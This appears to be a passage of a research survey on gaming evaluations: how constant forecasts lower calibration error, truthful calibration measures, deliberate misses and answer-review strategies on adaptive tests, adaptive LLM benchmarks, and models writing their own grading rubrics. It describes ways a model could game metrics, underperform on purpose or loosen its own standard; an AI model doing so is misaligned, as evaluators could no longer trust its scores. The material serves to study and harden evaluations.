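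Both this method and the coin-balancing strategy require the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. A language model usually answers a benchmark without learning which of its answers were right, so it can't use either. It can still lower its calibration error by making its forecasts less varied.

### Why a constant forecast can beat the truth

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, consider n forecasts whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The honest forecaster states each probability exactly. If the evaluator uses m bins, each bin holds about n/m forecasts, and chance alone creates gaps of order √(m/n). A forecaster who always says 50% puts everything in one bin, where the gap is of order 1/√n. For 1,000 questions, the expected ECEs are approximately:

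| Grouping | Honest forecasts | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bins | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 100 bins | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| One group for each distinct value | 0.33 | 0.010 |

The honest forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so all of their measured error is noise. More data shrinks both forecasters' errors but doesn't change which is smaller. With 100,000 questions and 10 bins, the error is 0.0032 for the honest forecaster and 0.0010 for the other. Even a miscalibrated forecaster can score better than the honest one. Someone who says 52% on all 1,000 questions is wrong on average, but has an expected ECE of about 0.020, compared with 0.032 for the honest forecaster.

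Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never increases ECE, smooth calibration error or distance from calibration. This holds for any set of forecasts and outcomes, not just on average. ECE doesn't rise because overestimates and underestimates cancel within a single group, whereas both count when they are in separate groups.

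The evaluator's choice of bins matters too. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, warn that it lets an analyst "fudge results (whether purposefully or unintentionally)". They also prove that if bins keep getting narrower while the number of forecasts in each stays bounded, the measured error of a perfectly calibrated forecaster never falls to zero, however much data there is. Their alternative needs no bins. It sorts the forecasts by value, keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and forecasts, and measures error by how far that total strays. A constant forecast at the true average still does well on this measure because it is calibrated.

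### Repairs

Haghtalab and colleagues proposed the first repair, random subsampling, in 2024. The evaluator includes each round with probability 1/2, calculates the smooth calibration error on only those rounds, and averages over all possible selections. A forecaster who uses a round with a certain outcome to balance a coin flip no longer knows whether both rounds will count.

In the coin example, this removes the whole advantage. A coin in the honest forecaster's 1/2 group contributes +1/2 or −1/2 if the sample includes it. A balanced pair in the strategic forecaster's group contributes the same amounts if the sample includes exactly one of its two rounds. Either way, the contribution is zero half the time, +1/2 a quarter of the time and −1/2 a quarter of the time, so both forecasters have the same expected error, about 2.8 over 300 rounds.

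The measure is complete and sound. Whatever the distribution of outcomes, the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible one, so misreporting can still reduce the error somewhat. The guarantee also fails if outcomes can react to forecasts. Haghtalab and colleagues describe an opponent who flips a coin, then produces only 0s if the forecaster said 0, and otherwise keeps flipping coins. Against this opponent, saying 0 throughout gives a much lower error than honestly saying 1/2.

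**Two bins with a random boundary.** Hartline and colleagues published an exactly truthful measure in August 2025, for yes-or-no outcomes that are independent and that the evaluator grades as a batch. It works as follows:

1. Draw a boundary at random between 0 and 1, and split the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each bin, add up the forecasts minus the outcomes, and square the total.
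3. Add the two squares, divide by T², and average over all boundaries.

An ordinary squared ECE divides each bin's squared total by the number of forecasts in the bin. With honest forecasts, every bin then adds about the same amount of noise, so a forecaster gains by using fewer bins. Without that division, noise can't be avoided by regrouping, because the variances of independent outcomes simply add up. The expected error is

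(error measured against the true chances) + (1/T²) × Σ p(1 − p),

where the sum runs over the true chance p of each outcome. Forecasts affect only the first term, and honesty makes it zero.

On the 1,000 questions above, the honest forecaster and the one who always says 50% now have practically the same expected error, about 0.00017, so the constant forecast no longer wins. It loses if the evaluator draws the questions at random from a larger pool, because some draws are harder than others and only the honest forecasts reflect this. The constant forecaster's expected error then rises to 0.00025.

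The measure is complete, sound and quick to calculate, and small changes in the forecasts don't make it jump, as they can with ECE. Its main drawback is that it assumes independence. Several questions about the same passage would violate that assumption, since a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Its values are also harder to interpret than an ECE because they are squared. Evaluators who want something more familiar can use another truthful measure from the same paper, which puts equal numbers of forecasts in each bin and squares the gaps.

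In October 2025, Lu and colleagues extended the method to questions with more than two possible answers. In one version, the evaluator calculates a squared error of this kind for each possible answer and averages the results. This score is truthful for any binning rule that doesn't depend on the outcomes. But it requires a probability for every possible answer, and a model answering an open question usually gives one answer and one confidence.

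Grading only the top answer gives the forecaster a new way to game the score, by changing which answer is on top. Suppose the true chances of four options are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Naming the first with 40% confidence adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the noise term (before dividing by n², where n is the number of questions). Naming the second with 30% confidence adds only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the worse answer gets the better calibration score.

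Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by n. In the example, the totals become 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.84 for the better answer and 0.21 + 0.70 = 0.91 for the worse one. This is much like the point for correctness that Damani and colleagues add to the Brier score. It should work for a language model that picks one answer and states a confidence. The correction is at most 1/n, so it hardly affects the measured calibration on a large test.

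Lu and colleagues also compared image classifiers using 5 bins and 2,000 bins. Under the usual ECE, the better predictors looked better calibrated with one number of bins and worse with the other. The truthful measures gave much the same ordering with both. But these measures are complete and sound only if the number of bins and the number of forecasts in each bin both grow with the size of the test.

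**The limit for sequential forecasts.** Gokul and colleagues proved in August 2026 that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster sees outcomes along the way. Suppose 20 fair coins come first, then 20 certain 1s. About once in a million times, all the coins give 0. The honest record then shows 20 forecasts of 1/2 and not a single 1 among them, which looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps saying 1/2 during the certain 1s ends up with 20 of each and looks perfect. A measure that rewards calibrated records will favour the false forecasts in that rare case, and the forecaster can be honest in every other. (This version of the argument assumes that the order of the rounds doesn't affect the score, but the full proof doesn't need that.)

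Because such cases are so rare, a measure can come extremely close to being truthful. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for ordinary sampling noise from the smooth calibration error, count anything below zero as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The most a forecaster can gain by misreporting then shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts, T, grows. However, the allowance makes the measure less sensitive. One allowance that fits their proof is T to the power −1/4, which is 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts, so the measure would barely penalize smooth calibration errors below 0.1.

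### Do trained language models exploit this?

No published experiment seems to show a language model learning to exploit binned ECE. The training methods discussed so far mostly reward each answer separately, often with a Brier score, and use ECE only for evaluation. The deliberately wrong answers that Tan and colleagues found came from flawed per-answer rewards, not from grouping.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result, from training the open model Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell during training, but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.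 The model had mostly shifted between a few confidence values it used often, until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

A forecaster gaming ECE would produce much the same pattern, but the reward in this experiment didn't favour it. Under a Brier score, a model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones scores better by giving the right ones higher confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute the pattern to a lack of exploration. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's confidences were below 50%, and training can reinforce only the values that a model produces. After they taught the model to use the whole range, training with the same kinds of reward improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers. That supports their explanation, since the incentives hadn't changed. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that trained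 models' confidences cluster on a few values, which right and wrong answers share.

Developers can lower ECE without making confidences more useful, and some ordinary methods already do this. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a rescaling step that reduced confidence on all questions alike, which lowered ECE by bringing overall confidence closer to overall accuracy. At the extreme, a model that is right 70% of the time can state 70% for every answer and have an ECE near zero. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls this "bucket collapse", and *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that the resulting ECE can be deceptively low. Neither paper presents it as a deliberate attempt to improve a score.

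*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ECE can fall when accuracy improves during training, even if the model's confidences don't change. If a model always reports 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its ECE drops from 0.35 to 0.15, although it has learned nothing about which of its answers to doubt.

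## Does doing badly early earn an easier test and a better score?

An adaptive test uses a model's answers to choose later questions while it is running, unlike a calibration measure, which groups a model's forecasts after the model has made them all. Early mistakes therefore bring easier questions, which is an advantage if the score is the percentage of correct answers. Most adaptive tests instead use item response theory, a statistical model that places question difficulty and test-taker ability on one scale, so the score accounts for how hard the questions were.

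### How the scoring works

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. A test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, which is measured in logits. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one logit higher, and 88% when it is two logits higher.

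An adaptive test repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the test-taker's ability from the answers so far. The first estimate is usually the average for all test-takers.
2. Ask the question that should tell the evaluator most. Under the Rasch model, a question's information is P(1 − P), which is highest when P is one half, so the best question is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.
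3. Update the estimate, and stop after a fixed number of questions or once the estimate is precise enough.

The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability at which the expected number of right answers, on the questions actually asked, equals the number the test-taker got right. If all the questions have the same difficulty b, it is

b + ln(right ÷ wrong).

A test-taker who gets 5 of 10 questions right at difficulty 2 therefore has an estimated ability of 2, while one who gets 9 of 10 right at difficulty −2 has an estimated ability of only 0.20.

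With a perfect score, there are no wrong answers to divide by, so the ability estimate is infinite. Some tests avoid this by combining the answers with a prior, which is an assumption that most abilities lie near the average. Others give every perfect score the same fixed value. The table uses a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Result | Percentage right | Maximum likelihood | With the prior |
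|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 at difficulty −2 | 100% | infinite | 0.66 |
| 9 of 10 at difficulty −2 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 of 10 at difficulty 2 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.42 |

With the prior, answering half of the hard questions correctly earns a higher score than answering all of the easy ones correctly, because many people of modest ability could answer all the easy questions. If the evaluator reports percentages instead, answering all the easy questions correctly scores 50 percentage points higher.

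### Missing questions on purpose

Suppose a model with an ability of 1 takes a 30-question test. If it answers honestly, the test settles on questions of difficulty 1, and the model gets about half of them right. If it deliberately misses five questions of difficulty 0 at the start, the test moves to easier ones, say of difficulty −1, and the model gets 22 of the remaining 25 right. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the test asked questions of difficulty 1 despite the misses.

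| Route | Right on average | Percentage right | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 honest answers at difficulty 1 | 15 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 5 deliberate misses, then 25 honest answers at difficulty −1 | 22 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 deliberate misses, then 25 honest answers at difficulty 1 | 12.5 | 42% | 0.49 |

The five misses raise the percentage correct but lower the estimated ability. The easier questions lower it further because they give less information about a model this able, so the misses have more influence on the estimate.

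This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the chance of being right at the model's true ability. The difference averages zero for honest answers, however easy the question is and however the test chose it, but is always negative for a deliberate miss. The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability at which the differences would add up to zero, so deliberate misses pull it below the true ability, and easier questions don't raise it back.

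The protection disappears if the evaluator ignores difficulty when comparing results. Suppose a short first stage sends each model to an easy form (difficulty −1) or a hard form (difficulty 1), each with 20 questions and a pass mark of 14. A model with an ability of 1 passes the hard form 6% of the time and the easy form 99% of the time. If a pass counts the same on both, the model has an incentive to do badly in the first stage. An evaluator could remove that incentive by reporting ability estimates, because 14 right answers give an estimate of 1.85 on the hard form and −0.15 on the easy one.

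In *Optimal adaptive testing*, Deb and Stewart (2018) work out more generally when a test-taker would fail a task on purpose. In their model, an evaluator commits to an adaptive test that ends in a pass or a fail. The test-taker knows their own ability and chooses how hard to try on each task. The test-taker doesn't mind effort, so the only reason to hold back is to influence which tasks come next. A job candidate, for example, might feign ignorance of a subject to avoid more damaging follow-up questions.

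The main condition is group monotonicity, which means nobody who should fail is better at any task than anybody who should pass. If this holds and one task is more informative than all the others, the best test uses that task every time and passes anyone with enough successes. Trying hard is then always the best strategy. If the condition fails, the evaluator may do better with less informative tasks, because the most informative one can give test-takers the wrong incentives. Even when the condition holds, the best test may lead some people to fail on purpose if no single task is the most informative.

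### Failing first and correcting later

Deliberately wrong answers lower the estimate only if they remain uncorrected. In 1993, the statistician Howard Wainer pointed out that some adaptive tests let people go back and change their answers. Someone could answer every question wrong, get a very easy test, and then correct the answers before handing it in.

With the Wainer strategy, all the final answers are honest, so no deliberate misses pull the estimate down. But the questions are far too easy to measure the person accurately. For someone with an ability of 2, a question of difficulty −2 provides about one-fourteenth as much information as a well-matched one, so thirty such questions measure ability about as precisely as two well-matched ones. The strategy mainly makes the score noisier, and whether that helps the person depends on how the test handles extreme results.

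*CAT and Test-Wiseness* (Gershon and Bergstrom, 1995) considered someone who answers all 30 questions of an adaptive test wrong and then goes back and corrects them. At best, people of lower ability gained 0.2 logits, enough to raise a 50% chance of a right answer to 55%. But they usually lost, because a single mistake during the corrections left their estimate below their true ability. People of high ability always lost, because a perfect score on very easy questions did not earn a high estimate. Anyone who left the test without making the corrections could lose 8 logits or more.

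Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018) found almost the opposite pattern in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*. They simulated 10,000 people taking a 30-question test drawn from a pool of more than 1,000 questions. When people could change any answer, high-ability people tended to gain from the Wainer strategy and low-ability people tended to lose.

The treatment of perfect scores probably explains much of the disagreement. Cui and colleagues used maximum likelihood for the final estimate and gave every perfect score a fixed value of 3.5. Suppose someone with an ability of 2 answers 30 questions of difficulty −2. They have a 58% chance of getting them all right and receiving 3.5, well above their true ability. One mistake lowers the estimate to 1.37. If the test used the prior from the earlier table, a perfect score would give only about 1.19, and the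 strategy would never help this person.

Cui and colleagues also tested ways to limit the changes. In the table, bias is the average amount by which the estimates were too high, and typical error is the root mean square error. Both are in standard deviations of ability.

| Changes allowed | Strategy | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | honest answers | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Any | Wainer strategy | 0.13 | 0.87 |
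| Any | random answers, corrected later | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Five at most | Wainer strategy | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Within each half of the test | Wainer strategy | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Within each block of five questions | Wainer strategy | 0.00 | 0.23 |

When test-takers could change any answer, the Wainer strategy quadrupled the typical error but raised the average score by much less. Answering at random first worked at least as well as choosing wrong answers, and it is easier because the test-taker doesn't have to work out the right answer to avoid it. Dividing the test into blocks of five questions, and not letting people return to an earlier block, removed almost all the effect and still let them correct ordinary mistakes.

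Simulated people always carry out the strategy as planned, which real people may not. Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999), in *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, used both simulated and live test data, and found that the strategy raised some estimates and lowered others. The outcome depended on five things:

- whether the test used maximum likelihood or a Bayesian estimate, which includes a prior
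- the person's true ability
- the standard error of the estimate
- how well the person carried out the strategy
- what decision the score was for

The last condition matters because someone likely to miss a pass mark can benefit from a noisier score even if their average score doesn't rise, as with certainty-based marking.

### Using the next question as a clue

In 1996, Kingsbury described a second strategy that needs no deliberate mistakes. If the next question seems easier than the last one, the last answer was probably wrong, so the person goes back and changes it.

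People are not very good at reading this hint. In two studies, Wise and colleagues (1999, *Examinee judgments of changes in item difficulty*) found that examinees could not reliably tell which questions were harder. In a third study, changing only guessed answers produced a small average gain, but applying the rule to every pair of consecutive questions produced an average loss, presumably because an examinee with good reasons for an answer already had better evidence than the hint.

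The gain is small even for someone who reads the hint perfectly. On a question with five options, ruling out a wrong first guess raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%. Cui and colleagues gave their simulated examinees this advantage whenever the next question was at least half a unit easier, and the average score rose by 0.05 under every review rule they tried.

### A case from a certification exam

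The American Society of Clinical Pathologists certified laboratory staff with a 100-question adaptive test, after which candidates could change their answers. Sekula-Wacura (2000), in *A Review of CAT Review*, examined three years of results from 29,293 candidates. Most changed few answers, and 99% changed 25 or fewer. The changes turned 990 fails into passes and 310 passes into fails, which supports letting candidates review their answers.

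Eight candidates had very different records. They changed more than half their answers, and their estimated ability moved by more than four standard errors. Sekula-Wacura looked at several of the extreme cases and found one candidate who had selected option 1 for every question, usually within a few seconds. During the review session, the same candidate spent about a minute on most questions and chose real answers. The number of correct answers among the first 20 questions rose from 3 to 14.

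This is strong evidence that somebody tried the strategy, but not that it worked. The large rise is the difference between meaningless answers and real ones, so judging whether the candidate gained would require an honest attempt by the same person. The test also limited the strategy by choosing questions close to the pass mark once 40% of a candidate's answers were wrong, so the candidate could not keep making the test easier.

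### Stopping while ahead

The computerised GRE, an admissions exam for American graduate schools, once had a different loophole. After a minimum number of questions, candidates could stop answering and let the time run out. Some therefore continued until they reached a question they expected to get wrong, then left it unanswered so that they avoided another wrong answer and kept all their right ones.

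A wrong answer changes the ability estimate most on a short test. Suppose the questions have an average difficulty of 0. A candidate with 12 right and 8 wrong has an estimated ability of about 0.41, and one more wrong answer would lower it to 0.29. A candidate with 54 right and 36 wrong has the same estimate, but one more wrong answer would lower it by only 0.03. A candidate who stops also gives up the chance of a later run of right answers.

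Perfect use of this strategy, applied to real answer records from a 90-question adaptive test, raised the average estimate by about 0.1 logits if the required minimum was very low and lowered it by about 0.1 if the minimum was high. A candidate just below a cutoff could gain 0.2 logits or more about 1% of the time. The GRE later changed its procedures.

### Letting people choose their questions

Many written exams let students choose which questions to answer. As in an adaptive test, students may then answer questions of different difficulty, but these exams usually lack a common difficulty scale to correct for this.

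Suppose 100 students choose question A and average 70 marks, while another 100 choose question B and average 60. The groups may be equally able and question B 10 marks harder, so the examiner should add 10 marks to every B score. Or the questions may be equally hard and the B group weaker, so adding marks would be unfair to the A group. Both explanations fit the same marks, so the examiner cannot decide from the marks alone whether to adjust the scores.

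A compulsory section helps because the examiner can compare students who did equally well on it. But the examiner must then assume that, among those students, the ones who chose A would have done as well on B as the ones who chose B. This assumption is doubtful if students pick the topic they know best, and the examiner can't test it from the exam results because nobody who chose A answered B.

Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, consider two remedies: helping students choose better, and adjusting the scores statistically, which test specialists call equating. They conclude that equating is possible but requires answers from people who did not choose their questions and were fully motivated to do well. Equating is impossible for portfolios, since every student may submit different work. Wainer and Thissen also conclude that choice does not achieve its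 usual purpose of bringing out each student's best performance. They consider choice without equating unfair unless whatever drives the choice is irrelevant to what the exam is supposed to measure.

Under the conditions described earlier, Deb and Stewart also show that assigning the most informative task throughout is still the best approach when the evaluator can offer a menu of whole tests.

Half of Wainer and Thissen's requirement is easy to meet with language models. An evaluator can have a model answer both A and B, or every question it would otherwise have abstained from, for little extra cost. The other half, full motivation, is harder to guarantee because language models can underperform on purpose.

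### Adaptive benchmarks for language models

A full benchmark can contain thousands of questions, many of which nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong. Researchers have therefore borrowed adaptive testing to save money and to separate models with similar scores. The methods below all estimate a question's difficulty from other models' answers.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted difficulties to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. Their version of item response theory also gives each question a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the chance P of a right answer rises with ability. A question's information is then a²P(1 − P), so the test tends to select questions that separate models well. This also made mislabelled questions rarer. About three in four 100-question tests drawn at random from MMLU included one,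 compared with about one in a hundred adaptive tests.

The researchers checked whether the scores were meaningful by measuring how far models' ranks on one benchmark were from their ranks on a second benchmark of the same skill. They also separated the effect of the scoring from the effect of choosing questions adaptively.

| Method | Average gap in rank, 10 questions | Average gap in rank, 500 questions |
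|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage right | 20.0 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, ability estimate | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.3 |

Adaptive selection helped a lot with 10 questions but hardly at all with 500, though even then it still reduced random fluctuations between successive versions of a model during training. On MMLU, the full method gave more valid and less variable results than random sampling with fifty times as many questions.

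Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used more than 3,000 models to estimate how difficult each question was, and stopped each test once the ability estimate was precise enough. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, estimates from 41 questions differed from those based on the full set of 5,600 by an average of 0.16. A model's estimated ability can also depend on which questions it gets right. Two models each got 83.3% of the questions right on WinoGrande, another reasoning benchmark, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on hard questions, which in this case also distinguished better between models.

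Two studies applied the method to safety benchmarks, where the "right" answer is usually to refuse a harmful request. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) measured how many questions a test needed before its ranking of ten held-out models correlated at 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. On AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 categories of risk, 6 of the 5,694 questions were enough, a reduction of 99.9%. For most of the other benchmarks, the test could be 80 to 95% shorter.

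The two exceptions were HarmBench, where random questions did as well as adaptive ones, and SafetyBench, where the adaptive test still had a correlation of only 0.82 after 3,000 questions, while random selection had reached 0.90 after about 556. Adaptive selection favours questions that separated earlier models well, and evidently those questions don't always reproduce the whole benchmark's ranking.

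*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. On three of them, about ten adaptively chosen questions predicted the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones, saving 97 to 99% of the cost. With 50 questions, random selection predicted the score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

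### When the test writes new questions

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, present Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method that creates questions for each model. It starts with questions that nine reference models have already answered. If a new model is much stronger or weaker than those nine, a program adds features that make simple requests harder and keeps the versions that the new model passes about half the time.

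Every model passes about half of its own questions by design, so the percentage right reveals very little about ability. The score comes from the difficulty of the questions, which is measured by having nine reference models attempt each new question 40 times. If a model failed deliberately, the search would move to easier questions, but the reference models' results would show that those questions were easy, and the new model would get a low ability estimate. Estimating difficulty from the new model's own pass rate would remove this protection.

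The new questions matter because estimates can be unreliable when the existing questions don't match the model's ability. On refusing harmful requests, the reference models had abilities between −0.76 and 1.05. The adaptive test put a new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, at 4.91, while the full set of existing questions put it at 3.60. After the researchers added 47 questions near its level, the two estimates were 3.12 and 3.28. The Wainer strategy exploits the same weakness, which arose here without any strategy.

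### Has anyone tested a model that steers?

None of these five studies seems to have tested a model that chose its answers to influence the next question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came closest by instructing models to be unusually cautious during an evaluation and trying to detect the change. But they used a fixed set of 196 questions and a separate 40-question ability check, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model tried to steer an adaptive test. The savings these studies report therefore apply to models that answer as they normally would.

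Language models can't easily use the strategies that human test-takers use. A model usually answers each benchmark question in a separate session, so it cannot see whether the next question is easier or go back to change an answer. The evaluator decides when the test ends. If the test is scored by estimated ability and doesn't allow review, missing questions on purpose also lowers the score. A model would have more opportunity to influence its test if the test were long and interactive and the model remembered earlier tasks, or if the test routed models to different forms and counted a pass on any form equally.

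It is easier for a developer to run the test several times and report the best result. Li and colleagues' method picks each question at random from the five most informative, so the questions can differ between runs. If the standard error is 0.3 and the errors are independent, the best of five results will be about 0.35 above the true ability on average.

Safety tests can violate Deb and Stewart's condition. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. Suppose an evaluator wants to approve only models that do both well. A model that refuses almost everything should fail, but it may do better on the harmful requests than a model that should pass. If one adaptive test mixed both kinds of request, such a model might improve its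 result by influencing which kind came next, depending on the test's rules. Scoring the two abilities separately would avoid this problem.

Giving every model the same questions prevents steering, because a model's answers then don't affect which questions come next. Spagliardi and colleagues used the same difficulty estimates to choose a fixed set of informative questions. On AIR-Bench 2024 this saved 99.8% of the cost, compared with 99.9% for the adaptive test, and on most of the other benchmarks it saved 80 to 92%. A fixed set is easier for developers to train on if it becomes public. But it keeps a benchmark's coverage the same for every model, whereas *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that adaptively chosen questions may no longer represent the full benchmark.

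## What happens when the model supplies the rubric or the belief it is judged by?

In an adaptive test, a model's answers influence which questions come next, but the evaluator still decides what counts as a good answer. Some training methods instead have the model write the rubric for its own response. Some honesty tests also take their standard from the model, by comparing what it says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake.

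A rubric score is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Rubrics can also list faults, such as recommending a dangerous dose. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies how models game fixed rubrics written by others. It credits a response with the weight of each fault the response avoids.

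Dividing by the total weight hides how demanding the rubric was. Suppose a user asks for a one-page summary of a drug trial, written for patients. A demanding rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, including the correct size of the benefit, the main side effects and the kinds of patients the trial excluded. The model's answer meets six and scores 0.60. Under an easy rubric that only requires the summary to name the drug, be in English and fit on one page, the same answer scores 1.00.

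Better answers lose fewer points under the demanding rubric, so the single-crossing condition holds. But even a perfect answer gains nothing from the demanding rubric, because it scores 1 under either one. A model that writes its own rubric therefore never gains by making it demanding, unless the evaluator adds a reward for doing so.

### Training a model on its own rubric

Yu and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Think-with-Rubrics* (May 2026). They started with the open model Qwen3-8B-Base and taught it, using examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write a rubric and then an answer. They then trained it by reinforcement on 27,000 instructions from a dataset that supplies a reference rubric for each one. A separate judge model checked the answer against both rubrics. In the main version, the reward was

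0.3 × (score under the reference rubric) + 0.5 × (score under the model's own rubric) + 0.2 × (format).

The format term is 1 if the rubric has ten criteria and falls steadily to 0 at five or fifteen. Yu and colleagues added it because they thought the model might otherwise write a few trivial criteria.

In the drug-trial example, switching from the demanding rubric to the easy one gains 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 but loses the whole format term, which is also 0.20, so the score stays the same. The switch would raise the score of an answer that met fewer than six of the ten criteria, but lower it for one that met more. Because the format term penalizes short rubrics but not easy ones, the model could write ten easy criteria and get the 0.20 gain while keeping the format term.

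The model also labels each criterion as a hard rule, which counts double, or a principle. If the answer meets six of ten criteria, labelling those six as hard rules and the other four as principles raises the score from 0.60 to 12/16, or 0.75. (The model writes the rubric first, so it would have to anticipate which criteria it was going to meet.)

The table compares the model before reinforcement learning with three versions that Yu and colleagues trained on different rewards. The second column averages three instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval, IFBench and InfoBench. The next two show how fully the model met its own rubrics. For the last column, another model used those rubrics to pick the best of several answers on RewardBench-2, a test of judging.

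| Rubric in the reward | Instruction-following | Own rubric met, IFEval | Own rubric met, IFBench | Accuracy as a guide for judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement) | 53.22 | 58.91 | 60.15 | 71.74 |
| Reference only | 56.81 | 68.70 | 75.12 | 74.55 |
| Own only | 57.17 | 69.00 | 75.45 | 68.13 |
| Both | 57.88 | 69.38 | 77.82 | 73.63 |

The benchmarks apply their own criteria, so a lenient self-written rubric can't raise the scores in the second column. The model trained only on its own rubrics did get better at following instructions. It did about as well as the model trained on reference rubrics, and both beat a conventional model that reasoned freely before answering and was trained on the reference rubrics (54.01).

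Own-only training's lead of 0.36 points over reference-only training is too small to mean much. It comes entirely from IFBench, where it amounts to about eight prompts, and Yu and colleagues report no error bars. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, own-only training had a larger lead on IFEval and IFBench, 43.21 to 39.55. On EvalAgent, a set of open-ended tasks with many unstated requirements, the 8B model scored lower with its own rubrics (43.02) than with reference rubrics (47.77).

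### Did the model make its rubrics easier?

Own-only training made the rubrics worse guides for judging than before reinforcement, which could be a sign of manipulation. Each training update applied to the rubric as well as the answer, so rubrics that happened to be easy to satisfy would have become more likely.

But the model met its own rubrics almost exactly as often as the reference-only model met its own, although the reference-only model had never been rewarded for doing so. If the rubrics had become much easier, the model should have met them more often. The rubrics did not become short either. On EvalAgent, they averaged 8.5 criteria and covered about 40% of the benchmark's own criteria, compared with 44% after reference-only training.

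Yu and colleagues suggest that the rubrics became cues for the model's own writing. A reminder to use capital letters may help a model that tends to forget, but it won't help a judge choose between two answers that both use them. Another possibility is that the rubrics drifted, because own-only training had nothing outside the model to correct a mistaken criterion. Both explanations fit the results better than a large shift towards easy criteria, though a small shift could have gone unnoticed.

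A second experiment removed the reward for the number of criteria and kept both rubrics in the reward.

| | With count reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria per rubric, IFEval | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Criteria per rubric, EvalAgent | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Score on IFEval | 65.61 | 64.70 |
| Score on IFBench | 24.83 | 25.85 |
| Score on EvalAgent | 50.12 | 45.62 |

Yu and colleagues found that the shorter rubrics merged several requirements into one criterion, which can make them harder to satisfy. For a task about describing an artwork, they report a rubric of 2 criteria with 27% satisfaction, compared with 13 criteria and 81% satisfaction under the count reward. The incentive does predict shorter rubrics, but a model that was shortening them to raise its score would not choose criteria that lowered it.

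That is only one task, and the lower count may have an innocent explanation. The original Qwen3-8B-Base wrote 4.2 criteria per rubric on EvalAgent, so the model may have gone back to writing shorter rubrics once nothing rewarded longer ones. The merged criteria may also explain the lower EvalAgent score, because an answer that meets three of four merged requirements gets no credit for them. The experiment shows that training can degrade a self-written standard, but not that the model gained by degrading it. Grading the same answers under the rubrics from both runs would help show whether it did.

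### Making a criterion earn its place

In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) also let the model being graded write its own criteria, but they use correct answers to decide which criteria count. The model attempts a mathematics problem several times and writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. A criterion counts only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if the correlation between meeting it and getting the answer right is above 0.2.

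Suppose four of eight attempts are right. A criterion that all eight meet earns no reward. A criterion met by three of the right attempts and one of the wrong ones has a correlation of 0.5 with being right, so it counts. This removes the reward for the easiest criteria, but with so few attempts some useless ones will still count. If four of the eight attempts meet a criterion that has nothing to do with being right, it has a 24% chance of counting.

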